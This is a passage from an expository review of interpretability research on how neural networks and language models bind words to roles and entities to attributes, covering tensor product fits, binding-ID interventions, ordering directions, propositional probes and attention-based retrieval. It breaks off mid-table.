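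They first checked whether the full stop's vector encoded the sentence. For each model, layer and type of text, they trained a small transformer to reproduce the text from that vector alone. These decoders made no errors on the simple sentences, and typically recovered more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences word for word.

They then fitted the formula to the full stop's vectors and fed its output to the same decoders. With roles for subject, verb and object, the decoders again produced the simple sentences perfectly. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. A scheme that used the preceding noun as each noun's role did substantially worse, although it had 301 roles instead of 12.

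For the complex sentences, roles based on each word's place in the syntax tree fitted much less well than bidirectional roles, which only count words from both ends. This was still true when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to output the tree itself. The result was less expected, because linguists usually describe a sentence as a tree and earlier research had found a good deal of syntax in language models. The full stop seems to hold mainly word order, from which a decoder can derive the syntax.

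This is evidence that one token can carry the bindings of a whole sentence. But the decoder was a separate model trained for the purpose, so the result doesn't show that the language model itself reads the bindings from that token.

For complex sentences, the decoders did better on the formula's vectors than on the real ones they had been trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 0.96 with the formula's vectors and 0.71 with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have the structure of a TPR, but only imperfectly. The decoder learns to rely on that structure, and the formula supplies a cleaner version of it. They connect this with what Smolensky in 1988 called limitivism, the view that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but never quite become them. Limitivism falls between Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network must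 implement a symbol system and the opposite view that theories of cognition can do without symbols.

Their account of the decoder is convincing, but it is less clear what the imperfections are. A least-squares fit leaves out everything that the words and their roles don't predict. A language model's representation of a full stop may also hold other information, such as the likely topic of the next sentence. A decoder that only has to recover the words would treat that information as noise, even if the language model depends on it. McCoy and colleagues accept that the imperfections might be useful, for instance in combining rule-like structure with statistical knowledge. The gap between 0.71 and 0.96 can't show whether the imperfections are errors or a second kind of content.

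### Replacing the whole input of GPT-OSS

To test whether a language model uses such a code, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b while it performed six tasks: solving short arithmetic problems, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of Python functions, putting sentences into the passive, putting sentences into the present tense, and turning statements into questions. For each task, they fitted one formula per layer and used its outputs as the replacements. They did this at all 25 layers for every input token except those in the instructions and worked examples, which they left unchanged because they were the same in every prompt. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the replacement vectors.

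They compared two types of scheme. In the first, a token's vector contains only that token's own role; in the second, it also contains the roles of all earlier tokens. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would contain one role-filler pair under the first type and five under the second. They also compared bidirectional roles with roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list called x". In the richest scheme, a role specified both a word's position and the position of the token whose vector contained it, so "spy" had one role in the vector at "helped" and another at "poet".

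The richest scheme was the most accurate on all six tasks. Its average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. This is much stronger evidence than the results for full stops, because the language model itself now processes the fitted vectors. Schemes with one pair per token were less accurate, so the information that GPT-OSS uses isn't confined to each word's own token (sense (d)). The advantage of task-specific roles over bidirectional ones is less certain, because the two schemes were close in the three sentence tasks and the task-specific scheme had somewhat more roles (1,130 against 993 in two of them).

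The researchers' own parsing program, not GPT-OSS, assigned the roles. It therefore told the formula which noun each adjective modifies, and working that out is a large part of understanding a sentence. The model still had to produce the answer. A sum with one contribution per number can't in general contain the product of two of those numbers, so it can't store the answer to 7 + −6 × 3 for every choice of numbers. The model could do the multiplication in the vectors of the tokens it generated, which McCoy and colleagues didn't replace.

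The measure also counts only correct answers. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right and scored similarly with the fitted vectors, but it may have made different mistakes.

### Withholding pairs from the fit

None of these results rules out atomic pair features. For the noun lists, McCoy and colleagues gave each of 300 nouns a filler vector of 300 numbers and each of 12 roles a vector of 100 numbers. These vectors are long enough for the formula to reproduce any set of atomic pairs.

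McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the fits with some pairs missing. For the letter networks, they removed every list with A in first position, B in second and so on up to F in sixth, and every list with these letters in the corresponding positions counted from the end. The remaining lists still included each of these letters in other positions. They then tested the fit on lists that contained the missing pairs.

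If the code is atomic, the formula provides no basis for predicting a withheld pair, but a decoder might still guess well by elimination. Suppose the fit excluded A in first position, C in third and D in fourth, and the test list is AMCDQW. The decoder can place M, Q and W. If it can also detect that A, C and D are somewhere in the list, it has three letters for three gaps, and a random arrangement will be right one time in six. In general, this baseline is 1/n! for n withheld pairs, which is 100% for one pair, 50% for two, 17% for three, 4% for four and under 1% for five. The test is therefore informative only with two or more withheld pairs.

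The fits clearly beat the baseline in nearly every case, especially with several pairs withheld. The exceptions were some first-layer fits to the seven language models' full stops, one of the six GPT-OSS tasks, and one kind of letter network.

These results depend on an extra term in the fit that penalises each coordinate used by the filler or role vectors. The fit therefore leaves unnecessary coordinates at zero, which effectively gives the vectors fewer dimensions. The penalty often made a large difference. In tuning runs on the full stops of three language models, accuracy with five pairs withheld was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. We would expect this if the unpenalised formula is flexible enough to fit each pair as a single unit and does so.

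The high scores are good evidence that the networks combine fillers and roles systematically, even though the penalty favours formulas in which fillers share dimensions. A compact formula can only predict the missing vectors correctly if the network's own vectors follow the same pattern. The vectors of the hand-built atomic encoder from the previous section didn't, and the fit failed on them completely. The scores don't rule out some atomic features as well, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge.

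Arithmetic and the interleaving transformer were the exceptions. In the tuning runs for arithmetic, accuracy with two withheld pairs was 0.43 even with the penalty, below the baseline of 0.5. Accuracy under the same conditions was 0.94 for syllogisms and 1.00 for the other four tasks. The interleaving transformer scored 1.00 in tuning but was not well above the baseline on the test lists.

Failure on this test is weak evidence for atomic pairs. Even with an exact TPR, a missing pair can be calculated only if the filler's vector is a combination of other fillers' vectors, or if the roles are related in a similar way. The arithmetic problems use only the digits 0 to 9, and a hidden state of 2,880 numbers has ample room for ten independent vectors. GPT-OSS might therefore multiply digits by roles even if the fit cannot predict 2 in first position. In the perceptrons and recurrent networks, by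 contrast, each of the 26 letters enters as a vector of ten numbers, so the letter vectors cannot all be independent. Whether the fit can predict a withheld pair thus depends partly on the size of the vocabulary relative to the network.

### What a good fit leaves open

A successful fit shows that the chosen roles are sufficient, but not that the network distinguishes all of them. For example, bidirectional roles, which count an item's position from both ends of the sequence, can imitate left-to-right roles if all those with the same position from the left share a vector. In the copying networks of 2018, merging roles this way reduced accuracy only slightly. The richest scheme for the Python task has 3,771 roles, and GPT-OSS may treat many of them as the same. McCoy and colleagues also assumed the same role-filler pairs at every layer, though different layers probably hold different parts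 of them. They note that one could find the smallest sufficient set of roles by removing roles until accuracy falls, but they did not try this because they aimed to find any TPR that fits.

All the texts also came from templates. Each arithmetic problem, for example, had three numbers between −9 and 9, one multiplication and one addition. The withheld-pair tests needed even stricter templates. If a noun's place in the sentence can vary, a noun withheld as a subject may still appear in the same linear position in another role, and the fit could learn from those sentences. McCoy and colleagues therefore used sentences in which each syntactic role always occupied the same linear position. This makes the test fair, but the test can't distinguish syntactic roles from linear ones. The evidence about which roles a model uses therefore comes from a different set of sentences than the evidence that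 it combines them systematically.

Because of the formula's own limits, a good fit also identifies neither the product code nor the components that write the bindings (sense (e)). McCoy and colleagues compare their aim to that of a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

### Position stored as magnitude

In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported recurrent networks that stored position by magnitude instead of direction. Such a code seems far from a tensor product, but ordinary decimal notation shows how close they can be. Let the fillers be digits and let the roles of first, second and third be the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list 3, 7, 6 becomes

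3 × 1 + 7 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.01 = 3.76

and the list 7, 3, 6 becomes 7.36. This is a TPR in which every filler and role vector has a single coordinate. The role vectors aren't linearly independent, so no linear operation can return the second digit. It is still easy to recover by taking off the whole-number part, multiplying what is left by ten and reading the new whole number. A decoder that works through the list one item at a time could do something similar.

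The same holds for longer filler vectors. If each letter's second-position vector is its first-position vector divided by ten, the formula fits exactly. It would probably also pass the withheld-pair test, since anyone who knows the scale of each position can calculate the vector for any letter in any position. But the code isn't localised in the ways that a TPR with independent roles is. A letter's vector points in the same direction in every position, so no direction is specific to one letter-position pair (sense (b)). Changing either letter moves the hidden state within the same subspace, so the positions don't have separate subspaces (sense (c)).

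DISCOVER therefore covers magnitude codes as long as they are sums. The size of each contribution may depend on the letter's position or the length of the list, because bidirectional roles reflect both. If it also depends on which other letters are present, which is possible in a network with nonlinear gates, the formula will fail. Magnitude codes also show why squared error alone would be a poor test. With the scales above, the squared size of the third letter's contribution is roughly a ten-thousandth of the first's, so a fit that ignored the third letter would have almost no squared error, but the decoder would misread the list.

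The finding by Csordás and colleagues is consistent with the good fits for recurrent networks, because a substitution accuracy of 0.99 can occur whether roles differ in direction or only in size. To tell which a network has, a researcher could check whether the fitted vectors for the same letter in two positions are multiples of each other.

### Systematic codes without systematic behaviour

A network that combines fillers and roles systematically should handle familiar words in unfamiliar roles. Networks often fail at this, as did those trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject. The withheld-pair test doesn't contradict these failures, because it withholds pairs only from the fit, not from the network's training. It shows that the vectors for pairs the network has learned follow a regular pattern, but not that the network will extend the pattern to new pairs.

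McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with word2vec, a 2013 model that learns one vector for each word. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", though later work questioned how reliable such relations are. The model is a lookup table, and nothing in its design requires related words to have related vectors. Where they do hold, the relations arise because training moves each word's vector to a suitable place. If the training text never contained "queen", the vector for "queen" would stay where it started, and the equation would fail even though the other words' vectors were well placed.

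A larger network might likewise form regular vectors only for the combinations it has trained on. The comparison is imperfect because a transformer processes every word with the same weights, which gives it more opportunity to apply a pattern to new cases. McCoy and colleagues raise the idea as a possibility for future research.

DISCOVER could help to test whether a regular code is enough for a network to handle new combinations. A researcher could train a network that never sees "hedgehog" as an object, fit the formula to the pairs it does see, and calculate the vector that should represent "hedgehog" as an object. The researcher would then feed that vector to the network's decoder. If the decoder responds correctly, it can read the new combination and the encoder has failed to produce it. If the decoder makes the same errors as before, a regular code isn't enough, because the decoder has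 learned to read only the combinations it met in training.

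## Tags that tie entities to attributes across tokens

A transformer has a vector at every token, so it can leave each item at its own token and tag the items that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt found tags of this kind, which they call binding IDs. In their passages about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the people are the entities and the countries are the attributes. They propose that the activations at "Alice" and "France" encode tag 0 as well as the person or country, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" encode tag 1. To complete "Bob lives in the city of", the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

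### Moving activations between passages

If the proposal is right, only the country and its tag in the activations at "France" affect the answer. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta, by replacing the activations at one token with those from another passage. If the other passage begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Peru, the activations at "Peru" should also carry tag 0, because Peru is in the first pair. When the researchers replaced France's activations with ones like these, the model gave the new country's capital as Alice's city and still answered correctly about Bob. When they replaced the first name as well, the model gave that capital for the new name and, when asked about Alice, spread its probability almost evenly over the options.

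During each replacement, they held the activations at all other tokens of the passage fixed, including later tokens that an ordinary run would have recomputed. The full stop after "France" therefore kept its original vector. Judging by the full-stop experiments described earlier, that vector may well have recorded that Alice goes with France, but the model's answer still changed to match the edit. For this task, the model uses the record at the entity and attribute tokens (sense (d)), whatever the other tokens contain.

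Feng and Steinhardt tested a simpler explanation, that the model pairs names with countries by their positions in the text, and found evidence against it. LLaMA and Pythia models apply position inside the attention heads at every layer instead of adding it to the residual stream, so a researcher can change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. When Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed, though they should have switched if position alone determined the pairing. Moving the countries had a small effect, making a country in a later position a more likely answer whichever name the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt therefore treated this effect as a bias and corrected their accuracy figures for it.

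These results are evidence against a model using position to look up attributes when it reaches the question. They don't show where the tags come from, and a model could still assign them by order of mention as it reads.

### Swapping the tags alone

Replacing a token's activations moves its content and its tag together. To change only the tag, a researcher has to know how the two combine. Feng and Steinhardt proposed addition:

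entity activations = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute activations = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is a content vector, b is a tag, and k is the pair's index, starting from 0. The tags on "Alice" and "France", b_E(0) and b_A(0), mark the same pair but need not be the same vector.

Nobody can measure the tags themselves, because adding a constant to every tag and subtracting it from every content vector would leave the activations unchanged. The differences between tags don't have this problem. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the average activations at the second country minus the average at the first. The countries in both places came from the same list, so their content vectors cancel, leaving Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to the activations at "France" gives

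f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

France now has Bob's tag. Subtracting the same vector at "Thailand" gives Thailand Alice's tag. Feng and Steinhardt call this a mean intervention. It changes the tag and leaves the content as it was.

They applied the edit to the countries, to the names, and to both. The table gives the proportion of answers that matched the original passage, for questions about the first and second person. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors of the same length in random directions.

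| Tags edited | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | n/a | n/a |
| Attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Entities | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The measure compares only the two countries in the passage, so an edit that merely confused the model would give about 0.5. Values near 0 mean the model consistently gave the other person's city. Editing both sets of tags restored the original answers, because Alice and France then had matching tags again. This is good evidence that binding depends on the match between two tags, not on either one alone.

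The edited bindings also affected further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65b, the question listed the favourite colours of people in various cities, and the model had to go from a person to a country, then to its capital, then to a colour. Accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.79 before any edits. Editing one set of tags reduced it to between 0.24 and 0.28, and editing both brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77.

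### How far the tags generalise

Tags seem to occupy a continuous subspace (sense (c)) rather than form a fixed list of symbols. Feng and Steinhardt took the difference vectors for the second and third pairs as the axes of a plane, erased the tags in a two-pair passage, and gave the pairs new tags from various points on that plane. LLaMA-13b answered accurately with most combinations, including tags well outside the range of the original three. Accuracy dropped to about 50% when the two new tags were close together, so the model can tell tags apart only if they are far enough from each other.

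Difference vectors estimated on one kind of content also work on another. On passages with three people and three countries, accuracy was 0.88 when the researchers replaced the tags with vectors estimated on the same task. It was 0.80 with vectors from passages about favourite foods and 0.71 with vectors from passages about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 0.31, close to the chance level of 0.33. Much of each tag is therefore independent of what it marks, though the lower accuracy with the shape vectors suggests that some of it is not.

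Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which a model bound items differently. They gave Tulu-13b, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, multiple-choice options such as "A: Positive" and "C: Negative", followed by a film review to classify. In another prompt, they kept the options in the same order but swapped the letters. Each option had the same content and position in both prompts, so its tag should have been the same. Yet copying the activations from the end of the option word and the space after it was almost enough to swap the letters in the model's answers. Those activations must have contained the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Direct binding is also localised by token (sense (d)), but a single place holds both items, so the model doesn't need to match tags across tokens.

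### Order of mention

In the passages about people and countries, the first person always goes with the first country, even in a version that lists both people before both countries. Tag 0 could therefore just mean "mentioned first".

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied order directly in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They used passages that put seven objects in seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M, and then had the model complete "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in that unfinished sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, such as layer 8, the boxes lined up along the main direction in the order they were mentioned.

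They then moved the activations for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In the coffee passage, one step changed the answer from the coffee to the stone, the second object, and two steps changed it to the map, the third. Three steps gave the map again, and four gave the string, skipping the coat. Across six sets of 1,000 passages, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list. The occasional repeats and skips make sense if the model represents order on a continuous scale, with each place covering a range of values.

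To separate order of mention from token position, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of various lengths before the passage, which moved every box to a later token without changing their order. The coordinate along the main direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length. They found a similar ordering direction in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama fine-tuned on code.

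Order is also different from binding. Dai and colleagues rewrote the passages so that they no longer linked objects to boxes, for example by saying that the bell and Box F were "scattered around". The order coordinates of objects and boxes still correlated almost as strongly as before, so the direction seems to number items whether or not they are related. A model can use these numbers for binding if related items have matching numbers, and the interventions show that the models do use them to choose an answer.

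Testing passages in which order and binding conflict would be informative. Dai and colleagues partly did this by putting seven objects in two, three or five boxes, so that the sixth object might be in the third box. Objects were still closer to their own boxes than to other boxes along the ordering direction. But later objects always went in later boxes, so even a rough record of order could produce this result.

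The two sets of interventions also act on different parts of the text. Dai and colleagues edited the box's letter in the question, which shows how the model specifies the item to retrieve. Feng and Steinhardt edited the passage, where the model stores the pairs. Both found low-dimensional codes (sense (c)), but neither study compared the two codes directly.

### Finding the binding subspace

Difference vectors can swap tags, but they don't show which tokens in a new passage are bound. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, therefore looked for a measure of how well two tags match. They assumed that there is a matrix H for which the number

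b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′)

is large only when k = k′, meaning that the entity tag and the attribute tag belong to the same pair. The expression multiplies each coordinate of one tag by each coordinate of the other, weights the products by the entries of H, and adds them up.

They estimated H for Tulu-2-13b, which has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers, in four steps:

1. Take a passage with two people and two countries and erase the tags, by moving both entity tags to their midpoint and doing the same with the attribute tags. The model can then only guess, so the correct country has a probability of 0.5.
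2. Add a vector x to the first entity and subtract it from the second. Do the same to the attributes with a vector y.
3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the correct country over questions about both people.
4. Calculate how the effect of x on F changes with y. This is a mixed second derivative, and it gives an estimate of H.

The fourth step works because tagging only the entities doesn't help, so the probability should rise above 0.5 only when x and y match. If F were exactly 0.5 + xᵀHy, the mixed derivative would be H. A probability can approximate this formula only when x and y are small.

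Feng and colleagues kept the 50 directions along which H was strongest, about 1% of the total. In passages with three people, they exchanged only this part of the activations between two names, or between two countries. This swapped the bindings of any two of the three pairs, although H came from passages with only two pairs. Random subspaces of any size failed. Distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a subspace for such swaps, succeeded with the first two pairs but not with the second and third. These results are direct evidence that the binding is localised by subspace (sense (c)).

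Feng and colleagues then combined H with linear probes to read facts from the activations, a method they call a propositional probe. The linear probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. The method matches each country, occupation or food to the name it has the highest binding similarity with, and returns a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

Each test passage contained six facts about two people. The propositional probe recovered all six from 97% of template passages, 55% of passages rewritten as short stories, and 26% of Spanish translations. Asking the model directly recovered all six from 100%, 93% and 40%, respectively. Some of the probe's errors come from word detection rather than binding, since the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish passages. Feng and colleagues also tried the 50-dimensional subspace from distributed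 alignment search, using an ordinary inner product as the similarity measure. It recovered all six facts from none of the template passages and at most 1% of the stories or translations. A subspace that can swap some bindings may therefore be unreliable for identifying which tokens are bound.

The method can also recover bindings that the model's answers contradict. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", questioning the model recovered all six facts from only 7% of template passages, but the propositional probe still succeeded on 98%. The tags seem to have recorded the passage correctly, and the instruction changed only how the model used that information.

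With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swapping their tags worked. Feng and colleagues suggest that the 50 directions include some unrelated to binding, or leave out some that are related to it. They also found that the subspace partly reflects the order of the tokens, in line with the ordering direction.

### Tags with two coordinates

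One number per entity is not enough when an entity has several attributes of the same kind. In the sentence "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", tagging both cities with Sean's number would not show which one he comes from and which one he lives in. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, by the same three researchers as the ordering study, argues that models use two numbers in such cases, one for the entity and one for the relation. The paper calls each combination a cell, and Perm would have the coordinates (1, 2), for the first entity and the second relation.

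They generated passages with several entities and relations and recorded the layer 15 activations at each attribute in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then predicted the two numbers using partial least squares, a regression method that finds the directions most useful for prediction. Two to five directions were enough for almost perfect predictions. Plotted along the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities separated one way and relations the other.

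The researchers intervened on the model's activations as it answered questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", in which it must infer the relation from an example. In a case where Jose lives in Berlin, they moved the activations at "Berlin" to many points on the plane and recorded the model's score for Berlin as the answer. The score was highest in Berlin's own cell and fell gradually in every direction away from it. Perturbing the activations within the subspace greatly reduced accuracy, while the same perturbation in a random subspace had little or no effect. Shifting the relation number in the example, for instance from "lives in" to the next relation, raised the score of the attribute that Jose had under that relation and lowered the score of the original answer.

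The relation number seems to reflect some of a relation's meaning as well as how many attributes have appeared since the last name. The researchers fixed the order of the relations for the first entity and shuffled it for the second and third. A projection fitted to the shuffled passages still predicted the original numbers fairly well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.8, and the reverse was also true. Attributes under relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar coordinates.

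A projection fitted to one topic often did poorly on another, but improved after the researchers shifted the activations by a translation vector. This improvement is weak evidence of a common structure, because the translation vector is an average difference for one cell, and choosing it requires the numbers that the projection is supposed to predict. A single vector that worked for every cell would fit well with the transfer of tags in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, since a constant shift leaves the differences between tags unchanged.

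If the cells form a regular grid, an attribute's vector is approximately the sum of its content, an entity tag and a relation tag. Together, the two tags carry more information than a single pair number, but the model can still attach them by addition.

### When addition is enough

Addition usually fails to solve the binding problem. It works for tags because each tagged item is at its own token. Take the vectors from the earlier worked example, cats = (2, 1) and dogs = (1, 3), and add subject = (1, 2) and object = (2, 3) as tags:

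| Sentence | Vector at "cats" | Vector at "dogs" | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 3) | (3, 6) | (6, 9) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (6, 9) |

The sentences can be distinguished by the separate vectors at the two tokens, but not by their sum, because f₁ + b₁ + f₂ + b₂ = f₁ + b₂ + f₂ + b₁. The sum shows which items and tags are present but not which go together. To keep two items and their pairings in one vector, a code must make each filler's contribution depend on its role, as tensor products do.

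A language model may need both codes. McCoy and colleagues' decoders reproduced simple sentences without error from the vector at the full stop, which would be impossible if that vector were only a sum of tagged words. But a model does not necessarily gather everything into one vector. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probes for the contents of up to seven boxes as a text adds and removes objects. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes could not recover the state of all the boxes from the final token's residual stream. The information could be there in a form the probes cannot read, but the result would be expected if the model leaves it at earlier tokens until it uses it.

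As with the standard transformer's letter lists, a good fit of the TPR formula cannot tell the two codes apart when each vector holds only one item. The reason is that f + b is a linear function of a tensor product, (f, 1) ⊗ (1, b). For cats as the subject, this is

(2, 1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1, 2) = [[2, 2, 4], [1, 1, 2], [1, 1, 2]]

The first column begins with cats, (2, 1), and the last row ends with subject, (1, 2). The matrix W in the formula can add these to give (3, 3) and ignore the rest of the table. The top right block, [[2, 4], [1, 2]], is cats ⊗ subject, the part that would be needed if the vector also held dogs. An additive tag is therefore a special case of the formula in which W discards the products.

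Mean interventions are a better test. With additive tags, adding the difference object − subject = (1, 1) turns cats + subject into cats + object exactly, and the same difference works for any other word. In a product code, the difference between the two roles depends on the filler. Averaged over cats and dogs, it is [[1.5, 1.5], [2, 2]]. Adding this average to cats ⊗ subject gives [[3.5, 5.5], [3, 4]], but the correct table for cats ⊗ object is [[4, 6], [2, 3]]. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments produced almost complete reversals with one difference vector for all names or countries, which suggests that the tags there are mostly additive. The results don't rule out a product as well, because the model only had to choose between two countries and an approximate tag might have been enough.

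Linear probes provide similar evidence if they succeed on words that were not in their training data. Suppose that cats is the single number 1, dogs is −1, subject is (1, 1) and object is (1, −1). The tensor products are then:

- cats as subject: (1, 1)
- dogs as subject: (−1, −1)
- cats as object: (1, −1)
- dogs as object: (−1, 1)

No straight line separates the subjects from the objects, so a single linear probe can't find the role for both words. Unbinding is still linear if the word is known. A quadratic probe can find the role for both words because the product of the two coordinates is 1 for subjects and −1 for objects. With an additive tag, the role changes the vector in the same way for every word, so a linear probe can detect it.

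Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained linear probes to distinguish who performs an action from who undergoes it in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. They varied word order and construction independently of role, and tested each probe on words not used to train it. The probes were almost perfect on the full residual stream. These models therefore have a role signal shared by many words, as an additive tag would be, though they may also have a multiplicative code.

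The signal was largely missing from the verbalizable workspace, a small subspace of the residual stream built from directions that make particular words more likely in the output. The probes did worse there than on a random subspace of the same size. Dawlah and colleagues also tried quadratic probes, in case the workspace held the bindings as products. Their results suggest that information about role lies mostly outside the directions that carry words (sense (c)), as Feng, Russell and Steinhardt assumed when they separated binding vectors from word vectors.

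### Object tags in image models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and give each patch a vector, so they could mark the patches of one object with a common tag. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that pretrained models, especially DINOv2, encode whether two patches belong to the same object, but does not establish that this improves performance on other tasks. Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the signal weakens roughly exponentially with the distance between patches, then levels off above zero. The pattern was the same for three types of probe, two image collections, and both DINO and CLIP models. A true object tag should be equally strong across the object, so much of the signal may be similarity between nearby patches. The signal also separates two objects of the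 same class less reliably than objects of different classes, which suggests that it partly reflects the object's class.

The evidence for tags is stronger in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. According to *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), these models index objects by their place in the image, much as language models index items by order of mention. This index, called a position ID, is independent of the object's features. One group of attention heads computes the relevant object's position ID, and another uses it to retrieve that object's features.

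## How attention uses the tags to retrieve a bound item

Tags are useful only if a language model can use them to get from one tagged item to its partner. Suppose the model is given the passage "The hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z and the bell is in box K", followed by the question "Which box is the jam in?" To answer, it has to get from "jam" in the question to "Z" in the passage. In a transformer, only attention heads move information between tokens, so they must retrieve the answer.

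An attention head applies linear maps to the residual stream to compute a query for the token that receives information, and a key and a value for each token that can supply it. Each supplying token's score is the inner product of its key with the query, divided by a constant. The head exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get the weights for mixing the values. The match between the query and each key therefore determines how much of that token's value the head copies. To retrieve "Z", a head needs a query at the end of the question that matches the key at "Z" better than the keys at the other boxes.

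### From the question to the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, traced this route in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They blocked attention between particular tokens and measured how often the model still named the right box. Accuracy fell from 98% to 37% when the last token of the prompt could not attend to the queried item in the question ("jam" in the example) in layers 11 to 16, and to 8% when it could not attend to the token after it either. Information about the jam therefore passes from the "jam" in the question to the last token, partly through the token after "jam".

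Patching the last token's vector showed what arrives there. In layers 16 to 18, the vector specifies which item to retrieve but does not yet contain the item. From the next layer on, it contains the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider three ways to specify the item:

- Positional: the box in the second pair, because the jam was in the second pair.
- Lexical: the box that goes with "jam".
- Reflexive: "Z" itself, by a pointer that started at "Z".

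Some questions require reflexive retrieval because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because tea comes later. For the question "Who loves tea?", a lexical search would therefore find no match at "Tim". But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim". Attention can copy this pointer to the "tea" in the question and then to the last token, which uses it to find the name.

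To tell the three apart, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which each would give a different answer. One prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They then copied the last token's vector from the Ann prompt into the Tim prompt:

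| What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the Tim prompt |
|---|---|
| The item in the second pair (positional) | jam |
| The item that goes with Ann (lexical) | ale |
| Pie, by a direct pointer (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied vector might already contain the word "pie" instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the prompt receiving the vector. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector from the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied it from one layer later. The earlier vector must have held a pointer, which could not retrieve "cod" from a prompt that did not contain it.

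Blocking attention gave further evidence that lexical and reflexive retrieval take different paths. For questions that need the reflexive pointer, blocking attention in layers 8 to 12 from the queried word to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions that allow lexical retrieval, accuracy was still 90% when the queried word could not attend to any of the items in the passage. A lexical search can use the word "jam" in the question directly, without first retrieving anything from the passage.

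### Longer lists

Most earlier evidence for retrieval by position came from passages with two or three pairs, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups of items. Position alone controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it determined only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there were items near the position specified by the copied vector, as if the model had located that position only approximately. The decline in the middle became steeper as the list grew from 3 groups to 20.

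The model compensates for this with lexical and reflexive retrieval. Which one it relies on more depends on where the answer falls within its group. If the answer comes last, as the box does in "the jam is in box Z", the model relies mainly on lexical retrieval. If the answer comes first, the model relies on reflexive retrieval, and if the answer is in the middle of a group of three, the model uses both. The pattern held in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, although the researchers tested only two of the models on all ten tasks.

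The blurring of position fits earlier evidence that tags vary continuously and are hard to tell apart when close together. Linear probes in the new study had the same difficulty because the vectors for middle groups overlapped more as lists grew. Feng and Steinhardt's almost complete reversals came from passages with two pairs. In a list of 20, editing the order tags alone would probably control far fewer answers.

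To see how well the three routes together explain the model's choices, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group i in the list a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · 1(i = l) + w_ref · 1(i = r)

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes pick out. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. The function 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional route thus raises the scores of several neighbouring groups, while the other two routes each raise the score of one group. The weights w_lex and w_ref also depend on the group's place in the list.

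They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's average choices for some combinations of p, l and r, then tested it on combinations left out of the fit. They scored its predictions by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
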